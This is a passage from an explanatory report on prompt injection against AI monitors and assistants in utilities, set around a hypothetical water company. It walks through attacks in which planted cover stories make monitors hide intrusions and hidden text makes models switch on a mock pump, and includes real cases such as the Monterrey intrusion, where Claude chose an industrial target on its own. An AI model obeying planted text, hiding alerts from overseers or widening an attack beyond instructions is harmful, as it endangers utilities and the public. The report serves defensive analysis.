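Cover stories worked much better. Canale had another model write a plausible reason for the attacker's activity. That model received only the verdict and tried a different story if the attack stayed open. The successful stories were ordinary, such as an approved emergency repair or a routine health check. Flash-lite closed 22 per cent of the remaining attacks at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent at the first attempt, and the share was the same after four.

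The remaining attacks exclude those the models had already closed with no injected text. Flash-lite missed 19 of 46 that way, and Gemini 4 missed 4 of 28. Eight rounds of cover stories hid about 15 of the other 27 attacks (56 per cent) from flash-lite, fewer than the 19 it missed through ordinary mistakes. A utility that tests a monitor only against injections could overlook the larger source of missed attacks.

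An outsider attacking Eastmere would not see the monitor's verdicts, so the first-attempt success rates are the better guide. These rates come from only a few dozen attacks in one researcher's simulation. Roughly one in six first attempts succeeded against a model newer than GPT-4o mini, even though the model was instructed to treat every field as untrusted data.

*ALIBI* (2026) describes a similar attack on language models that inspect suspected malware. The planted text presents the file as a legitimate security tool and gives innocent reasons for its unusual functions. The model follows its original instructions but reaches the wrong conclusion.

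Defences that look for instructions hidden in data are less effective against false statements, because a false statement isn't an instruction. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI tools that examine seized computers in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. In one demonstration, they planted a note that claimed automated analysis had identified two photographs of rhinoceroses as triceratops and told the model to disregard the original label. A small open model then answered that the case contained no rhinoceros pictures.

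The model did cite the note as its reason, which would have given an investigator something to check, unlike a summary that omits an event without saying so. The demonstration was a single run, and the model could not have looked at the pictures because the software passed it only text.

False claims in injected text don't always mislead a model. Breitinger and colleagues cite work by Thornton (2026) that tested eight code-reviewing models on code with planted comments containing the false claim that it had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the models' verdicts.

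The 68 per cent from GPT-4o mini is a poor estimate for any product on sale today because models differ too much and old results go out of date quickly. When Shah tested eight models on the same injected cloud logs, the share of trials in which a model ran the attacker's command ranged from 0 to 86.2 per cent. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92 per cent of undefended labels, but the real rate was zero.

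There is almost no evidence from working security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found persistent gaps in resistance to attack and testing under real conditions. None of the experiments above tested whether a person reading the monitor's output would have noticed the mistake.

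### An intrusion that leaves ten log lines

The rates so far mostly describe a single log entry or alert, but an intrusion usually leaves several. Suppose an intruder at Eastmere leaves ten log lines, each containing a false claim of authority, and an undefended monitor labels each line separately. If each line is suppressed independently at Pandey and Bhujang's rate of 0.68, all ten disappear in about 2 per cent of cases (0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02), and on average about three lines stay visible.

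If the injected text works either on all ten lines or on none, the monitor misses the whole intrusion in about 68 per cent of cases.

The answer probably depends on how alike the lines are. GPT-4o mini ran with its randomness set to zero, so the 68 per cent mostly reflects differences between entries, such as the type of attack or the field that held the text, rather than chance. When Canale repeated a run with randomness at zero, all 169 alerts received the same verdicts as before. Ten nearly identical lines from one scan would therefore tend to receive the same label. Labels would vary more among lines from different stages of an intrusion, such as a login, a new program and a large transfer of data.

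Some lines may also contain no field the attacker can write in. If one of the ten records only network addresses and times, a monitor that labels each line separately will label that one without seeing any injected text. The model might still miss it, but not because of the injection.

Eastmere's monitor writes one summary covering all ten lines, so the attacker may need to succeed only once. A forged marker that seems to end the log, or a note approving the night's activity, could keep the entire intrusion out of the summary. On the other hand, nine suspicious lines might outweigh a false explanation in the tenth. Pandey and Bhujang's rates of 96 per cent with no defence and 38 per cent with constrained output apply to summaries of single entries. They did not test batches of lines, so the rate for ten lines is unknown for both labels and summaries.

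Canale's simulation, which used no injected text, gives some idea of how losing alerts relates to missing attacks. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack (53 per cent). As a result, 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected (44 per cent) had no alert left open. The two shares are close because attacks averaged fewer than two alerts each. Spreading the evidence over several alerts protects a company only if there are enough of them and the model doesn't misjudge them all in the same way.

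On a real night, the ten lines would sit among thousands of harmless ones. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security centre, where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, by contrast, 60 per cent of the entries were malicious. An Eastmere operator reads that nothing happened overnight almost every morning, so a report that omits the attack won't look strange.

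### From security alerts to plant alarms

Related research on industrial uses of language models has not shown whether injected text can suppress alarms. *PVDetector* is about detecting injected text, and Watson and colleagues did not measure missed alarms in their paperwork tests. They wrote that they knew of no earlier literature on injection attacks against industrial documents.

The basic weakness should carry over to a model that summarises alarms, because it also receives text from several sources at once and has to select what to leave out. A false explanation might even be harder to recognise in a plant. Smuggled database commands look much the same at every company, and models' training data probably includes many examples. But a low-level alarm at Eastmere could mean a burst main or staff draining the tank to clean it. The monitor needs local information to tell which, and a maintenance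 note is a natural source.

In Watson and colleagues' work-order test, false corrections were far more effective than requests to omit something. A note claiming that the level gauge has been reading low since its last service may therefore work better than an order to ignore the alarm.

Getting the text to the model at the right moment is harder, though. An attacker can put misleading text in a web request itself, but a tank level reading contains no text. To hide Eastmere's low-level alarm, the attacker would have to plant text somewhere else, such as in a comment or a tag description, and have it in place when the level falls. The attacker would also need a separate way to make the level fall.

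A monitor that handles alerts and alarms together makes this easier. Eastmere's monitor puts both into one half-page summary, so text in a log from the billing site enters the same input as the tank's alarms. An outsider without write access to the plant's systems might still influence what the monitor reports about them. This follows from how the monitor works, but nobody appears to have tested it.

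Suppressing the AI monitor's summary also does less to hide an alarm than an alert. SCADA shows the low-level alarm on the operator's screen whatever the monitor writes, and the alarm stays active while the tank remains low. By contrast, an intruder who copies files may leave a short burst of log entries that no one opens. For alarms, the summary matters most when hundreds arrive together and the operator relies on the monitor's ranking. It also matters after an alarm clears. If the level drops below 2 metres at 3 a.m. and recovers by 4 a.m., the day operator may learn of it only from the summary.

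An alarm is also easier for ordinary software to check. Software can determine that 1.8 metres is below the 2-metre limit by comparing two numbers, and no maintenance note can change the result. A program that compares the summary with SCADA's own alarm list could find a missing alarm without using a language model. There is often no equally simple test for whether a login belongs to an intruder.

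## Can injected text make an AI assistant operate equipment?

An AI monitor without tools can only mislead the people who read its output, but an AI assistant that can write to control-system tags can also operate equipment. In two public demonstrations, hidden text made a language model switch on a simulated pump. Whether the same attack would damage a real plant depends as much on the plant's own protections as on the model.

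### A PDF, a web page and a mock pump

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the blogger veganmosfet described an attack on an assistant connected to SCADA. The assistant was Claude Sonnet 4, running in Anthropic's desktop application. It used a free MCP server that lets a model read and write tags in WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software. A simple mock-up replaced WinCC.

In the scenario, an engineer uses Claude for both SCADA work and office tasks. An email arrives with a PDF that looks like a request for a pay rise but also contains an encoded instruction in tiny white letters on a white background. When the engineer asked for a summary, Claude summarised the letter correctly but also issued a tool call that set the pump's tag to "on".

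The application can ask the user to confirm a tool call. veganmosfet assumed that the engineer had grown tired of these requests and chosen to always accept them, so no confirmation window appeared. Otherwise, the engineer would have seen a request to write a pump tag just after asking about a pay rise, which might well have looked odd. The story ends with the pump damaging several machines, but the mock-up contained none.

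In November 2025 veganmosfet, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, repeated the attack with a web page, a home-made agent and six models, all of which switched on the mock pump. The smallest was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on the blogger's own computer. The others were a larger Qwen model, MiniMax-M2, and three OpenAI models: gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

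The November post traces the messages between the programs, so it is possible to follow the attack from the page to the tag:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page. The agent sends the model this request, along with its standing instructions and a list of tools. One of the tools sets a tag.
2. The model replies with a tool call containing the page's address. The agent downloads the page and converts it to plain text. The planted passage is transparent in a browser, but plain text has no colours, so the model receives the passage in the same form as the rest of the page.
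3. The agent adds the page to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. The model generates another tool call, this time with the name of the pump's tag and the value "true".
5. The agent passes the call to the MCP server, which changes the value in the mock SCADA system.

All the ordinary software in this chain worked as intended. Agents are useful partly because they can act on what they read without a new request from the user. The fault lies at step 4, where the model treats text on the page as an instruction. By step 5, the agent has a correctly formed tool call but no information about why the model made it.

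The agent's standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user asked for something else. The write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. Neither the instructions nor the warning prevented the writes, though they may have caused some earlier attempts to fail.

At Eastmere, a work order containing text planted by a customer could replace the web page at step 2, and the rest of the chain would be the same.

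### What the demonstrations leave open

The blogger veganmosfet showed that this chain of events is possible with each of the six models by making it happen at least once. The runs are very weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because veganmosfet changed the wording until it worked and published no count of failures.

One planted text, a fake system error followed by a forged approval from the user, worked on all four open models. GPT-4o required a new text that presented the write as part of a game, and GPT-5 took still more work. The blogger thought reliable wording for GPT-5 was achievable with more time, which implies the published wording was unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in both demonstrations.

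The blogger also had advantages that an outsider would lack. The planted texts named the exact tag, and the blogger could watch each attempt and revise the wording. The November agent also had no confirmation step. But an attacker doesn't have to get every detail right. The text for GPT-4o gave the pump's new value as 1, and the model changed this to "true", which the tag required.

Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a working water plant or a realistic simulation of one. The closest evidence comes from agents that repair computer systems and from simulated power plants and grids.

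### Agents that repair computer systems

Many companies now use language-model agents to find out why a website or cloud service has failed. These agents read logs and measurements, infer a cause, and recommend or carry out a repair. An assistant at Eastmere that works out why a pump tripped would do much the same job.

In a peer-reviewed paper at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Pasquini and colleagues tested whether outsiders could choose the repair in three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They planted text in the logs that recommended one of three harmful remedies: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to an older version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting.

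The experiment combined the three applications with two agent designs, two models and the three remedies, and ran each combination five times. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1.

Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as successful when the agent proposed the attacker's remedy. Their 90 per cent success rate therefore measures harmful recommendations, whether or not anyone would have carried them out. Shah's test on cloud logs came closer to measuring actions because it counted the commands that models ran.

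The test conditions also helped the attacker. The applications had no real fault, and the alert that started the agent came from the attacker's flood of faulty requests. An agent investigating a genuine failure would also find evidence of the true cause, and might settle on that instead. Another language model judged whether each proposed remedy matched the attacker's, but relying on it seems to have had little effect on the results, because the researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

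For comparison, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten common injection wordings and ran each three times against the easiest target. None of them worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6 per cent of these runs and then suggested countermeasures.

In one run, the planted text blamed an outdated web server without giving its version, and the agent looked up the exact version and added it to its report. The false diagnosis then contained a correct detail that an outsider would not be expected to know, which gave a reviewer more reason to believe it. This is worrying for any utility that relies on a person to approve an assistant's proposals. At Eastmere, an assistant that had accepted a false story about a faulty level gauge could add the gauge's real readings and last service date.

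Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that puts a neutral label in place of every log field an outsider can write to, before the agent reads it. When they repeated the attacks, none succeeded. They did not claim the defence would stop text arriving by other routes. Eastmere's assistant reads manuals and work orders, where the free text is often the useful part.

### A simulated control room

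*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the operators of a simulated nuclear power plant. Five copies of one model each filled a different control-room job, such as reactor operator or safety adviser. Software classified each proposed action by its possible impact. Minor actions took effect at once, while more serious ones had to pass a set of rules that stood in for a human supervisor.

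The attacker, also a language model, could send up to ten messages per session. It could pose as a regulator, a manager or an equipment supplier, or send messages through a compromised helper agent. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. This is a stricter test than checking whether a tag changed, because the simulator calculates the result and no one has to judge the model's words.

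Researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7 per cent of sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 in 11.4 per cent each, and Gemma 4 in 12.1 per cent. The models had different weaknesses. A third of the attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four.

Attacks generated afresh for each model did more damage than replayed ones. In a separate set of 574 sessions per model, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 per cent. Part of the increase may come from the attacker adapting to each model, but the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways. Claude was safer than GPT in the replayed attacks but less safe in the fresh ones, so a utility shouldn't choose a model based on one such score.

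Ten additional safeguards, including a second approval for serious actions and a requirement to cite a written procedure, reduced GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the safeguards act only when a model states its actions in a recognisable form, which Claude did less often.

Attempts to mask a pressure alarm succeeded in only 7.8 per cent of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1 per cent with Claude. The researchers credit a rule in code that blocks tampering with certain alarms, but this explanation is uncertain because the rule was off in half of the test configurations. In the replayed attacks, Gemma 4 lost a safety function in 7 of the 18 sessions of this kind (38.9 per cent).

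These attackers had an advantage over someone who plants a note in Eastmere's maintenance records, because they exchanged several messages with the operators and learned roughly what effect each one had. The plant was an abstract text simulation without a detailed reactor model, so the results are better evidence about whether deception can lead a group of models into unsafe decisions than about how a real plant would respond.

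### A simulated power grid

In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a small open Qwen model in charge of a simulated grid with overloaded lines. The model had to bring the loads back within limits by changing setpoints. Some attacks planted a fake operator order to use an extreme setpoint. Others falsely stated that all readings were normal, or told the model to make changes too small to fix anything.

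A checking program tested each of the model's commands on a copy of the simulation before it could reach the grid. The program rejected any command that would overload another line or make an existing overload more than about 5 per cent worse. In 60 attack runs, the grid never ended in a worse state than if the model had done nothing, and the system never reported a recovery that had not happened.

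The model itself was probably trying to follow the planted order, because rejections rose sharply when that order was present. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many of these attacks would have worked without the checking program, so the 60 runs show how well the check worked but not how dangerous the injections were.

The orders to make tiny changes can pass any such check because the changes do no harm, but they leave the overload in place. Zhou and colleagues scored recovery separately, so they did not count a run in which the model did nothing useful as a successful attack. For a utility, an assistant that fails to act during an emergency can be as harmful as one that acts wrongly.

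The checking program also needs accurate data on the state of the grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews tests of language-model agents in power systems and points out that none of the tests falsifies the evidence that both the agent and its check rely on. An attacker who could alter meter readings might therefore get a harmful command past both.

There is less evidence on buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating and ventilation, concludes that practitioners have no systematic way to tell which jobs the models are suitable for in the field. The US Department of Energy has released a testbed for AI agents in operational technology (OT), so more evidence on OT may follow.

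### From a changed tag to physical damage

Engineers can review and test a PLC's program before use and then leave it unchanged. *A-CPES* (2026), a paper on AI agents in energy systems, explains that they can't do this with an agent because what it does depends partly on what it has just read. The plant's older protections are valuable here because they work the same way whatever the assistant has read.

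Some writes have no lasting effect on the equipment. A PLC repeats its program many times a second, so if a tag only reports whether the pump is running, the PLC soon overwrites any value an assistant puts there. But if the tag is an override, such as a command to keep the pump off, the PLC applies it until someone clears it. The November mock-up stored whatever value it received, so it could not show this difference. Lasting damage usually takes more than one accepted write. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents acting as attackers can turn access to a PLC into sustained physical impact.

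The table shows how common protections would work against a hijacked assistant at Eastmere. Eastmere already has the float switch and the alarms, and its engineers could add the limits to the PLC.

| Protection | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit in the PLC | A pump start level of 0 metres | Start and stop levels almost equal to each other |
| Limit on the size and number of changes | A sudden large change, or dozens of small ones in an hour | One small change that does harm |
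| Interlock: the float switch | A tank that overflows | A pump that stays off while the tank empties |
| Slow process with a SCADA alarm | An empty tank, if an operator responds in time | Harm that happens in seconds, or an alarm that staff explain away |
| Manual control | A wrong command, once staff notice it | Anything that happens before they notice |

**Range and rate limits.** A range limit makes the PLC refuse values outside set bounds. The limit has to be enforced in the PLC or in other software that every command passes through. If only the operator's screen checks the value, an assistant that writes through MCP may bypass the check. The assistant must also have no access to the tags that store the limits, or an injection could change a limit and then the setpoint.

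*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a stricter version on a real plant, an industrial air-drying system with a language-model assistant. Every command from the assistant goes through one piece of software, which checks that the tag is on an approved list, that the value is in range and that no person has recently written to the plant. The software also limits the size of each change, the total change per hour and how often changes can be made. If it accepts a command, it writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses. An injection that got through could still move a setpoint, but only slowly, and it would leave a record.

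Two setpoints can each be within their allowed range and still damage a pump in combination. Suppose Eastmere's tank falls by half a metre an hour when the pump is off and rises at the same rate when it is on. With setpoints of 3 and 5 metres, the pump starts once every eight hours. If an attacker moves them to 4.00 and 4.02 metres, it starts about every five minutes. The tank stays full enough that no level alarm sounds, but large motors heat up each time they start, so the pump's motor could overheat or wear out early. The PLC could prevent this by requiring a minimum gap between the setpoints or a minimum rest between starts.

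Zhou and colleagues found many cases of this kind on their simulated grid. They collected 42,410 unsafe commands and ran them through a weaker check, which required only that each value be within its permitted bounds and that the command cause no new violation. The 63.2 per cent that passed made an existing problem worse without creating another. The researchers chose grid states that were already in trouble, so this is not the share of unsafe commands that would pass in normal operation.

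**Interlocks and safety systems.** An interlock stops the particular accident its designers anticipated. If an attacker raised Eastmere's stop level to 7 metres, the pump would keep running past the high-level alarm until the float switch cut its power. The switch is hard-wired, so no tool call can disable it, but it can't start the pump to refill an empty tank.

Plants with more dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controller, that shuts equipment down when a reading reaches a dangerous level. A water company might use one to shut off the chlorine supply when a detector finds leaking gas. An assistant connected only to SCADA cannot command such a system unless someone has linked the two. Shutting down is the right response to a gas leak, but at a pumping station the shutdown itself may cause the harm an attacker wants.

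Water systems often change slowly, which gives people time to correct a mistake. Suppose an injected command sets an override that keeps Eastmere's pump off when the tank falls to 3 metres. If the level keeps dropping by half a metre an hour, the low-level alarm sounds two hours later, and the tank runs dry four hours after that. In those four hours, an operator can clear the override from the SCADA screen, or go to the site and start the pump by hand if it has a local switch.

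Some harm takes only seconds. When a large pump stops suddenly or a valve closes too quickly, a pressure wave can travel along the pipe and burst it. No operator can react in that time, so the pipe depends on equipment such as slow-closing valves and surge tanks for protection.

Time helps only if the operator also understands what is happening. An operator who sees the low-level alarm may ask the assistant about it, and the assistant may still have the attacker's text in its input. If that text attributes the alarm to a faulty gauge, the assistant that stopped the pump will give the operator a reason to ignore the alarm. The operator could check the level without the assistant by reading a second gauge or calling someone who can see the tank.

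**A permitted command can be harmful at the wrong time.** Eastmere's assistant can stop the pump because staff sometimes need to stop it, for example to repair a leak. The same command is harmful when the tank is low and the fire brigade is drawing water. It contains no value that a range limit could reject, and it doesn't trigger the float switch. Treatment plants have a similar problem with chemical doses. The permitted range has to cover both winter and summer, so a disinfectant dose that suits cold, clean river water may be permitted in August even though it is too low.

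Engineers can turn some of these cases into rules. Eastmere's PLC could reject any remote command to stop the pump when the tank is below 3 metres. But if the pipe between the pump and the tank burst while the level was low, the operator would need to stop the pump at once, and the rule would prevent that. The utility would then have to let operators override the rule from the SCADA screen without letting the assistant override it too. That is possible only if the PLC or the software in front of it can identify which of them sent the command.

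## Has this happened, and is it a likely way to attack a utility?

No public report up to late 2026 appears to describe a confirmed prompt injection against a utility's own AI system. The closest case is from Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found the prompt in a malicious script belonging to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group typically targets transport and energy, and hands promising victims to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

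The script downloads and installs further malware. It also contains a comment, which does nothing when the script runs, about a subject that AI companies train their models to refuse to discuss. ESET believes the comment was meant to make an AI tool stop analysing the script at that point. Help Net Security mentions no case of this working.

Even if the trick had worked, it would have affected malware analysts, not an AI monitor or assistant at a power company. It also differs from the injections that researchers have tried on log monitors, because it is meant to make the AI refuse to answer rather than give a false verdict. A person waiting for an answer would notice a refusal, but a refusal could do more harm in a system that sorts thousands of files automatically and treats any file without a verdict as clean.

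### Why the lack of cases proves little

Attackers have had few targets so far. Most of the utility products that suppliers describe are pilots, trials or recent releases, and most can only read data and give advice. Generative AI is more established in office work. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, 82 per cent of US state and territorial technology chiefs in a 2025 survey said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The survey didn't cover water companies.

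An injection would also be hard to recognise afterwards. If planted text led Eastmere's assistant to stop the pump, SCADA might record only that the assistant's account had changed a tag, and staff could reasonably blame a model error. To find the cause, an investigator would need the full text that the model had received, including every document it retrieved. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many utilities keep this text. If an injection led the AI monitor to leave an intruder out of the shift summary, there might be no visible event to investigate.

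Reporting rules don't fill the gap. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They encouraged organisations to report suspicious activity and mentioned mandatory reporting only for those already required to report to DOE. They asked for the time, place, type of activity and equipment involved, but not for anything an AI system had read.

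Surveys of AI security tend to be too broad to show how often prompt injection happens. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. The most common incidents came through compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces, a category that could include some prompt injections but also many attacks using stolen passwords.

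### Attackers who use AI

News reports about AI and utilities mostly concern attackers who use a language model to help them break in. These attackers already control the model, so they don't need prompt injection, and the victim may not use AI at all.

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, describes how an unknown attacker got into the utility's office network in January, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program for use inside the network. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected.

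Claude identified a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office, and judged it a valuable target. The attacker had not told Claude to look for control systems. A single password protected the gateway's web page. Claude studied the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords suited to this victim, and ran a large automated guessing attack. The guesses failed, and Dragos, an industrial security firm, found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

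WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing centre, similarly concludes that AI let someone with no apparent OT expertise use existing techniques to find a path towards the plant within hours. OpenAI later said it had banned the accounts involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

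The Siemens advisory also describes attackers using AI themselves. They find poorly protected S7 controllers through internet scanning services, then use AI-generated scripts to read and write the controllers' memory. They get in partly through default or minimal passwords, and disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA judged that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and did not describe any physical damage.

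This activity is distinct from the attacks that disrupted American water systems that summer, although Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, discussed the two together under a headline about AI supercharging hacks of utilities. The FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers in the water attacks, not Siemens ones. Nobody had publicly attributed those attacks to AI by October, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Experts in Sabin's article said that AI reduces the time and skill attackers need but does not fundamentally change how they get in.

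AI could still become very good at attacking control systems. Help Net Security reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested leading models against an isolated copy of a factory's control network. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and one went from the network's edge to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. The test's rules required human approval before any physical action.

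### Injections in office and developer software

Attacks and research demonstrations against AI assistants are better documented in offices and software companies. In a real attack in July 2025, someone used an access token with too many permissions to add malicious code to the public repository for the Visual Studio Code extension of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to Help Net Security, the code contained a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data.

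*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, reports that the malicious code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error, and changed nothing in their systems. AWS replaced the token and issued a clean version. Getting the prompt through the supplier's release process was a serious failure, but the case doesn't show whether the assistant would have obeyed it. A utility that accepts automatic updates to its AI tools depends on its suppliers in the same way.

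Researchers have also attacked Amazon Q through the files it reads. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms the problem and lists the conditions: an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file with commands such as find or grep. Programmers use these commands constantly to search their files, and the assistant could run them without asking for confirmation. Invisible control characters could hide the planted instructions.

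GeminiJack, a weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant, is closer to how an outsider might reach an assistant like Eastmere's. The security company Noma discovered it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document, email or calendar invitation. When the assistant retrieved that item in a search, the instructions could make it send company data to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything.

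SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* presents this as a possible attack, not one that criminals had carried out. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, the search product it had relied on.

The Google Cloud log flaw that Tenable reported in December 2024 is the case most like Eastmere's AI monitor, but it too was a researcher's demonstration.

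The two known attempts by real attackers are the Amazon Q code, which failed, and the comment in the Ukrainian malware, which has no reported result. The demonstrations are better evidence that the weakness exists in products from large, well-funded companies, but they don't show how often attackers use it, and none involved a connection to physical equipment.

### The easier way in

Attackers disrupted dozens of American water systems in the summer of 2026 without needing to fool any AI. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and EPA described intruders who connected to controllers over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Utilities could no longer monitor or control the attached equipment. At least one organisation found changes in its controllers' programs.

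The attacks caused flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. They also led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods, according to a CISA alert that MeriTalk covered in *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Minnesota alone reported attacks on more than 30 systems, though no city there reported worse water quality.

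The FBI and EPA counted at least seven affected states on 30 July, and Forescout and CyberScoop reported at least 12 in August. No government had publicly named the attackers by then, though some officials told reporters they suspected Iran.

On 3 August, the security company Forescout found 4,407 Rockwell controllers reachable from the internet, 2,844 of them in the United States. The count includes controllers outside the water sector. Twenty-two were in cities that the attacks had hit, but Forescout could not confirm that attackers had touched those devices or that they belonged to the water utilities. It also found no confirmation that the attackers had exploited a software flaw, though they could have achieved the reported effects without one on controllers with missing or weak protection.

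A study by the security company Securin found that attackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers through default or missing passwords between November 2023 and January 2024. TechRadar covered the study in *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*.

Suppose Eastmere's controller sat on the internet without a password. An attacker could find it with a scanning service, connect, lock the staff out, and know almost at once whether this had worked. To stop the same pump through Eastmere's assistant, the attacker would have to get a note into the maintenance records, wait for an operator to ask a question that retrieved it, and rely on the model to make the right tool call. In the public SCADA demonstrations, the model made the right call after repeated changes to the wording.

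An attacker who is already inside the SCADA system has even less need to deceive an AI system. In Booz Allen's test, a model found that one gateway had live connections to fourteen control devices. From there it could send commands and falsify the operators' screens. Someone with that access could hide a falling tank level from both the operator and the AI monitor.

In many cases the AI monitor would also have no evidence of the intrusion to suppress. Forescout found that more than 70 per cent of the exposed American controllers were on large mobile carriers' networks, which usually means they connect through a cellular modem. Traffic to such a controller can bypass the office network. Eastmere's monitor would then miss the intrusion unless the utility collected the modem's logs, whether or not the attacker had planted text.

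Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that companies following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards should have little risk from AI built into control software. The standards divide a plant into zones and allow only specifically approved connections. They would limit what a hijacked assistant could reach, but wouldn't stop it from using a write tool that the utility had approved.

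### Why an attacker might still try it

An attacker can plant text as well as break in through an exposed controller, so the two methods aren't alternatives. Someone probing Eastmere's billing site needs only seconds to add a false explanation for the traffic, and can send the same one to thousands of other companies.

Suppose an attacker uses the same method against 1,000 utilities, 50 of which have an AI monitor that reads the planted text and can close alerts. If the text works as often as Canale's cover stories did on their first attempt against Gemini 4 (17 per cent), it would hide an alert at about eight utilities. If 500 had such monitors, the number would be about 85. The deployment figures are invented and the success rate may not carry over to real plants, but the calculation shows why an attack that is barely useful today could become routine as more utilities install AI monitors.

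The attempt carries some risk for the attacker. Crude planted text can backfire, as it sometimes did in Canale's tests, and it leaves evidence of what the attacker was trying to do. An ordinary cover story is less risky than an order to ignore the traffic.

How much an attacker gains from prompt injection also depends on their goal. The people who locked operators out of their controllers in July did not try to stay hidden for long. The people using the scripts aimed at Siemens controllers want to stay hidden while they prepare, so the scripts are disguised as monitoring tools. An attacker who already deceives human defenders this way has an obvious reason to deceive an AI monitor too.

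The Monterrey intrusion suggests another use for prompt injection. The attacker controlled part of the office network but failed to get through the gateway to the plant. If the utility had an AI assistant that could write to SCADA, the assistant would be another route to the plant. An intruder on the office network could edit the maintenance records the assistant reads, and might be able to see its answers and try again.

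That intruder might not need an injection, though, because they could use a stolen staff account to ask the assistant to stop the pump. Injection would be more useful if only a few operators could use the write tool but many employees could edit the documents the assistant reads.

Attackers could also use AI tools to prepare injections with less effort. During the Monterrey intrusion, Claude repeatedly revised its attack programs based on what worked. The same kind of model could read a utility's public documents and draft maintenance notes in the language the utility's staff use. No public case appears to show an attacker doing this to a utility.

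### Which facts would change the balance

An attacker who wants to disrupt a water supply has a better chance by attacking an exposed controller than by using prompt injection. Injection is more plausible as an addition to a quiet intrusion, mainly at utilities where an AI monitor decides which alerts people see. The conditions behind this judgment could change within a year or two.

One is the number of easy targets. Forescout counted 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026. The decline may have accelerated for the MicroLogix 1400, one of the two models that the summer attackers targeted. Forescout found 2,224 of those online on 3 August, and Securin found 791 on 17 November, according to TechRadar. The two companies may have counted differently, so the true fall could be smaller. If utilities keep disconnecting controllers, attackers will have more reason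 to look for paths through the office network, where many AI systems run.

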